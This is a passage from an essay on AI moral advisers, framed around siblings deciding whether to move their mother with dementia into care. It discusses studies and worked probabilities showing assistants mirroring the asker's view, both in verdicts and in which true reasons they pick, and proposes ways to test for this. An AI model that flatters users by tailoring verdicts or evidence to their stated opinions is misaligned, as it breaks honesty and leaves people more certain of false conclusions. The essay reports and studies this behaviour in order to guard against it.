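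Posing as an opponent works only if the model treats the asker as one, and her wording may reveal her real view. One of OpenAI's mildly conservative test questions asks for the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico. It states no opinion but hints at one. OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective when the wording leaned slightly and became moderately biased when it was emotionally charged. Charged liberal wording had the strongest effect. If the sister describes her mother's falls in frightening detail and then adds "I think it would be wrong to move her", the model may respond to the fear in her description instead of the opinion she states.

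Both answers could then match because both follow her real view. Suppose this happens in 20 cases out of 100, and the pair works properly in the other 80. If the move is right, both verdicts favour it in 52 of the 100 cases (20 false matches and 32 real ones). If the move is wrong, both favour it in 28 (20 false matches and 8 real ones). The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9, and a match in her favour raises her confidence to 74% instead of 86%. A match against her real view keeps its ratio of 4, because following her wording can't produce it.

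Stored memory causes the same problem. An assistant that keeps information from earlier conversations may already have a record that the sister has spent a month looking at care homes, in which case the sentence she adds for the second query will hardly hide her view. Switching memory off, as in the paired test, solves this for her, but an auditor who does so measures only how the assistant behaves without information about its user. People who leave memory on may get more mirroring than the published rate. An auditor could estimate the difference by creating accounts with opposite histories and putting the same neutral question to each.

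### Random variation between runs

Models can also give different answers to the same question. Anthropic warns that each run of its even-handedness test generates new replies, so results may vary by more than the reported margins of error. In a single pair, chance can turn a split into a match. Suppose each verdict has a 10% chance of being reversed at random. With s at 0.5 and a at 0.8, both verdicts will favour the move in 37% of cases where it is right and 13% of cases where it is wrong, a ratio of about 2.8 instead of 4. With s at 0.9, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because more than half of the matches in favour of the move are due to chance.

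An auditor can detect this kind of noise by looking for pairs in which the AI tells the supporter that the move is wrong and the opponent that it is right. Neither mirroring nor a fixed independent judgement can produce that result. With a 10% chance of reversal and a mirroring rate of 0.5, about 5 pairs in 100 would show it.

The asker can reduce the noise by running each version three times in new conversations and taking the majority verdict. The chance of an accidental reversal then falls from 10% to about 3%, and the ratio for a match rises from 2.8 to about 3.6. This assumes that whether the model mirrors the asker depends on the case and doesn't change from run to run. Each verdict also takes six conversations. An auditor can automate them, but few people worried about a parent would go to the trouble.

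## Whether the assistant should advise rather than judge

The third reply is that the assistant should advise without giving a verdict. On this view, the sister needs considerations to weigh, questions that test her reasoning and the best arguments against what she already thinks, but she doesn't need to be told whether moving her mother is right. If she judges that for herself, it matters little that the assistant's verdict would have been worthless.

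The reply suits anyone who agrees with Hills that people should understand their moral beliefs as well as hold them. It also relies on something models do fairly well. Zhu and Lazar found that leading models could list most of the points philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma.

### Two ways an argument can convince

Goldman distinguishes two ways hearing an argument can justify someone in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, the hearer has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the hearer infers from how well the speaker argues that the speaker is an expert, and so is probably right. In Goldman's example, one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other offers none in return. A novice who can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound may still take them as a sign of greater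 expertise.

Suppose the assistant tells the sister that her mother will settle less easily as the dementia gets worse. If she confirms this with the doctor and sees why it is a reason to move sooner, her justification is direct. If she instead decides that the assistant must know what it is talking about because it has answered all her worries, her justification is indirect. Only indirect justification requires the assistant to be a good judge, and its fluency doesn't show that it is one.

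The siblings can check most of what anyone says about their mother, so they can get direct justification more easily than Goldman's novices can. But Goldman points out that novices are usually unaware of many of the defeaters that might undermine an expert's argument. The sister has this problem too, because she can check every statement the assistant gives her but not the ones it leaves out.

### An adviser that applies the asker's values

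Before today's chatbots existed, *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) described software that would tell people which option best fits their own moral principles. Someone who cares about animal welfare could ask it for a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms. Giubilini and Savulescu think that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information or because emotion distorts their judgement, and that software could help with all three.

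The artificial adviser is modelled on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge described by the philosopher Roderick Firth. The observer knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passions, and judges consistently. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the artificial adviser takes its values from the user, so each recommendation is conditional on that user's principles.

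Its advice therefore depends on the audience by design. It may advise the sister in favor of the move and the brother against it, and be right both times about what their principles imply. It can be an authority on the facts and on what follows from a set of values, but not on whether those values are correct.

Unlike an assistant that mirrors opinions, this adviser can disagree with its user. In one of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples, the adviser tells a user who wants to help others as effectively and impartially as possible that he should give most of his income to charity. He may then give more than he had planned, or conclude that he doesn't accept the principle after all. Giubilini and Savulescu count such unwelcome answers as a strength of the design, because the answers push people to make their principles and their judgements about particular cases consistent.

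This partly answers an objection in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) that an adviser with user-supplied values risks becoming an echo chamber. The adviser would repeat the user's principles, but not necessarily the user's conclusions. How far it repeated the conclusions too would depend on how it learned the principles. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that it could ask what the user considers appropriate in various circumstances and work out rules from the answers. If it asked the sister on the night of a fall, her answers would probably reflect her opinion about the move, and the adviser would then present that opinion to her as something it had deduced from her values. It would be safer to ask a month earlier, about unrelated cases. But values change, and *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people often don't hold them explicitly or recognise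 them.

The design would also have moral experts install basic filters, so that the software never advised killing or stealing, for example. Galatolo and colleagues reply that deciding what to filter already means taking a position on right and wrong. On the questions the filters cover, the adviser would give fixed verdicts, which would be as reliable as the experts who wrote the filters. The filters would not settle whether the siblings' mother should move.

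Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the adviser could take account of the values of other people affected by a choice, which would help the siblings more. If they entered their mother's values, it could give them both the same answer about what those values imply, though it could not tell them how much those values should count against her safety. Researchers still use Giubilini and Savulescu's basic design. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which proposes an adviser made of several language models, treats it as the foundational one.

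### An adviser that asks questions

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) make two objections to this design. First, the user is too passive. After choosing his values, he only has to accept or reject each recommendation, without needing to understand how it follows from them. If the machine stopped working, he might decide little better than before he had it. Second, nothing encourages him to question the values themselves. Lara and Deckers cite Savulescu and Maslen, who concede that a similar design might encourage deference instead of deeper reflection. The unwelcome answers partly meet the second objection, but only for users who stop to think about them. Others may just obey the machine or ignore it.

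Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that starts with no list of values, neither the user's nor the designer's. The user suggests a solution, the assistant questions it, and the user has the last word. The assistant would have six functions:

- checking the factual claims behind the user's judgement;
- pointing out unclear concepts;
- finding errors of logic and inconsistencies;
- comparing the judgement with the main positions in ethics, with common sense and with the law;
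- warning about conditions that impair judgement, such as hunger or lack of sleep;
- advising on how to carry out the decision.

The assistant might ask the sister how she knows that falls are less dangerous in a care home, and what she means by "safe". It might also ask whether she would let her own children overrule her for the same reason, and how much she slept last night. She can check most of what it tells her, or see its point for herself. It could be an authority on facts and on whether her beliefs are consistent, without claiming to be one on whether the move is right.

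The doubtful function is the comparison with ethics, common sense and the law. *AI Moral Enhancement* observes that this comparison brings in substantive moral content, although Lara and Deckers present it as neutral. Someone has to decide which views are plausible enough to mention. Choosing the questions also takes moral judgement, because an assistant that asked only about the mother's safety and never her wishes could lead the sister to a conclusion without stating it.

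Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent a bias towards particular values. Galatolo and colleagues object that this proposal leaves out what pattern of reasoning the assistant should follow. They also tested how well openly available models produced explicit moral reasoning. The models varied considerably and had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which usually means working out what best explains the available information.

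In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later expanded the proposal into SocrAI, an assistant that also relies on continuous questioning. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) likewise reject advisers that merely tell people how to act. They argue that people become better motivated when something inspires them to act morally.

Giubilini and Savulescu's design is mainly meant to help people make better decisions, while Lara and Deckers's is meant to improve their reasoning. If the siblings have a week to choose, a good decision may help their mother more than an improvement in their reasoning would.

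An adviser that offers only reasons also leaves the result dependent on how well the asker weighs them. If people are right 60% of the time on their own, like the sister in earlier examples, an adviser whose questions raised this to 70% would help them as much as a judge that repeats their view half the time and is right 80% of the time otherwise. Without the repetition, the same judge would get them to 80%. Giving up verdicts therefore matters little only if no judge that avoids repeating the asker's view is available, or if the adviser's questions help a great deal. Nobody has measured how much such questions help on moral issues, because that would require agreed answers.

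### True reasons, chosen to suit the asker

The main objection to the third reply is that an assistant's choice of reasons can follow the asker's views, just as its verdicts can. In tests, current models' justifications have shifted with the user's stated view. Suppose all ten of these statements about the siblings' mother are true.

| Reasons to move her | Reasons not to move her |
|---|---|
| Another fall could kill her | She has said several times that she wants to stay |
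| Nobody is in the house at night | She still understands the risk |
| She would settle more easily now than later | Her friends live nearby |
| The sister can't keep driving over every evening | A paid carer could sleep at the house |
| Her dementia will get worse | The move would be hard to reverse |

The assistant shows the sister the first three reasons on the left and the brother the first three on the right. Everything it tells them is true and relevant, and it gives no verdict.

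Suppose each reason, taken alone, should multiply the odds in favour of its side by 1.5. If the sister saw all ten, they would cancel out and she would remain 60% confident that the move was right. But she sees only three, all supporting her side, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 three times and becomes 84% confident. If the brother began 60% confident that the move would be wrong, his three reasons also make him 84% confident. They now disagree more than before they asked, and each can defend the change with facts that the other would accept.

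The missing reasons would also have changed how much weight the ones she saw deserved. The fact that nobody is in the house at night is a weaker reason for the move if a carer could sleep there. Goldman's novices don't know about defeaters of this kind. Even though the sister no longer has to trust the assistant's verdict, she has to trust its choice of which reasons to give her.

She can't tell from the list alone whether the selection was fair. If someone drew three reasons at random from these ten, all three would favour the move about 8% of the time. If eight of the ten favoured the move, this would happen 47% of the time. A one-sided list may therefore mean that the assistant is following her views, or that the case for the move is much stronger.

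Selected reasons are at least easier to correct than mirrored verdicts. If the assistant always mirrors, the siblings learn nothing from comparing its two opposite verdicts, but comparing their lists gives them six true reasons, three on each side. The sister could get the same six by asking again as an opponent of the move. Neither list mentions the carer, so she should also ask what both have left out.

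The truthful version of the chatbot simulated by Chandra and colleagues selects evidence in much the same way. It has two true pieces of evidence, and one chosen at random would point to the wrong answer 40% of the time. If the user has just voiced the wrong answer and the chatbot picks whatever suits her, the probability that at least one piece supports her is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A user who believes the choice was random multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time the evidence supports her, just as the sister did.

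A chatbot that could not invent evidence made fewer users certain of something false than one that could. But it still did so significantly more often than an impartial chatbot, even when it flattered users only one time in ten. When the researchers also warned users about flattery, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot if the flattering chatbot flattered users at least two times in ten.

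The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that could invent evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones. They compare this with a result in economics showing that a strategic prosecutor can win more convictions even when the judge knows his whole strategy.

The sister has more defences than the simulated users, who could only voice an opinion and read the reply. She can ask for the opposing evidence, think of some herself or phone her brother. Even so, the simulation is a good reason not to rely on accuracy and warnings alone.

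### An experiment with three styles of advice

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, studied how an adviser's style affects people facing moral dilemmas. Their 31 participants in South Korea each considered three dilemmas: whether to report a friend's old hit-and-run when an innocent man is facing trial for it, whether to tell a friend that her fiancé is cheating, and whether to spend one's wedding savings on a homeless sibling. For each dilemma, they made a choice, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

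The researchers gave the model a different style for each of a participant's three dilemmas. In the agreeing style, the model praised the participant's choice and criticised the alternative. In the non-challenging style, it avoided judgement and stressed that the decision was the participant's own. In the neutral style, it set out the pros and cons of both options and asked the participant to consider the other side.

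Participants changed their choice in only 3.2% of sessions, or about 3 out of 93. Their confidence rose by an average of 9.0 points after the agreeing style, 8.4 after the non-challenging style and 4.7 after the neutral one. They also rated their own open-mindedness on questions such as whether they had considered that they might be wrong. These ratings averaged 5.2 out of 7 for the neutral style, 4.3 for the non-challenging style and 4.1 for the agreeing one.

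This is a small study of single conversations about imaginary cases, and all the participants had experience with AI. The open-mindedness scores are self-reports, and some of the questions partly measure what the chatbot did. One is whether the participant could learn from challenging questions, which is difficult if the chatbot hardly asked any. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so nobody can say whether the neutral style led to better choices.

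The result for the non-challenging style matters most for the third reply, because an adviser can leave the verdict to the siblings in two ways. It can tell the sister that this is a personal decision and that she knows her mother best, or it can present her brother's case to her. In this experiment, the first approach raised confidence almost as much as open agreement did.

### What to require of an adviser

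The most useful precaution is to get the list of considerations before the assistant knows the asker's view. The sister can describe the case neutrally in a new conversation, ask for the main considerations on both sides, and save the answer. She can then give her view and ask the assistant to test her reasoning against the list. Lara and Deckers want the user to propose a solution first, which would reveal her view at the start. With the list already made, the assistant can question her proposal without leaving out the points against it. Her description may still reveal her view, so she should also ask what someone who disagreed with her would add to the facts.

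The assistant should also present the strongest case against her view. The best way to check that it has done so is to show the case to her brother. If he can easily improve it, the case was too weak. As with a devil's advocate, the existence of a counter-argument doesn't show that she is wrong, so she has to judge the argument itself.

An adviser also shouldn't always give both sides equal space. If the mother had fallen ten times and twice set fire to the kitchen, listing three reasons for the move and three against would make the question look closer than it was. To avoid this, the adviser has to say which reasons matter most, which is much of what reaching a verdict involves. It can't weigh the reasons usefully without some moral judgement of its own, so the third reply only reduces the need for a trustworthy judge.

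An AI adviser that reaches a verdict should state it plainly and say whether it reached that verdict before or after learning the asker's view. An unstated verdict can still affect which reasons the adviser puts first and how much space it gives each, and the asker can't discount an influence she doesn't know about. Stating the verdict risks encouraging the deference that advising is meant to avoid, but the adviser could reduce that risk by waiting until the asker has written down her own conclusion. If its policy is to give no verdicts, it should follow that policy whatever the asker thinks.

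A tester can check all this by adapting the paired query to compare the reasons the model gives to askers with opposite views, including their order and emphasis, rather than its verdicts. In the example above, the siblings' lists have no reasons in common. A fair adviser would give both siblings much the same list, although it might reasonably spend longer on the points each had overlooked.

### Advice that askers take as a verdict

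Some people will treat advice as a verdict even when the adviser declines to give one. In interviews by Ryu and colleagues, most participants thought the non-challenging style was insincere, but some took it as tacit approval. One recalled relaxing and feeling able to "push forward with this decision". Askers may therefore not see an adviser as neutral, even when it tells them the choice is theirs.

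Some evidence points the other way. Participants' sense of responsibility for their decisions didn't differ clearly between the styles, which Ryu and colleagues take as consistent with people seeing the AI as an aid to thinking rather than the decision-maker. But the study was too small to measure this well. People can also feel fully responsible for a decision while being surer of it than they should be. The sister might insist, correctly, that she made up her own mind, even though the assistant had chosen every new reason she considered.

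Participants who had made up their minds preferred reassurance from the adviser, while those who were unsure preferred to have their views challenged. If the adviser gives the opposing case only on request, that case will mostly reach people who already have doubts.
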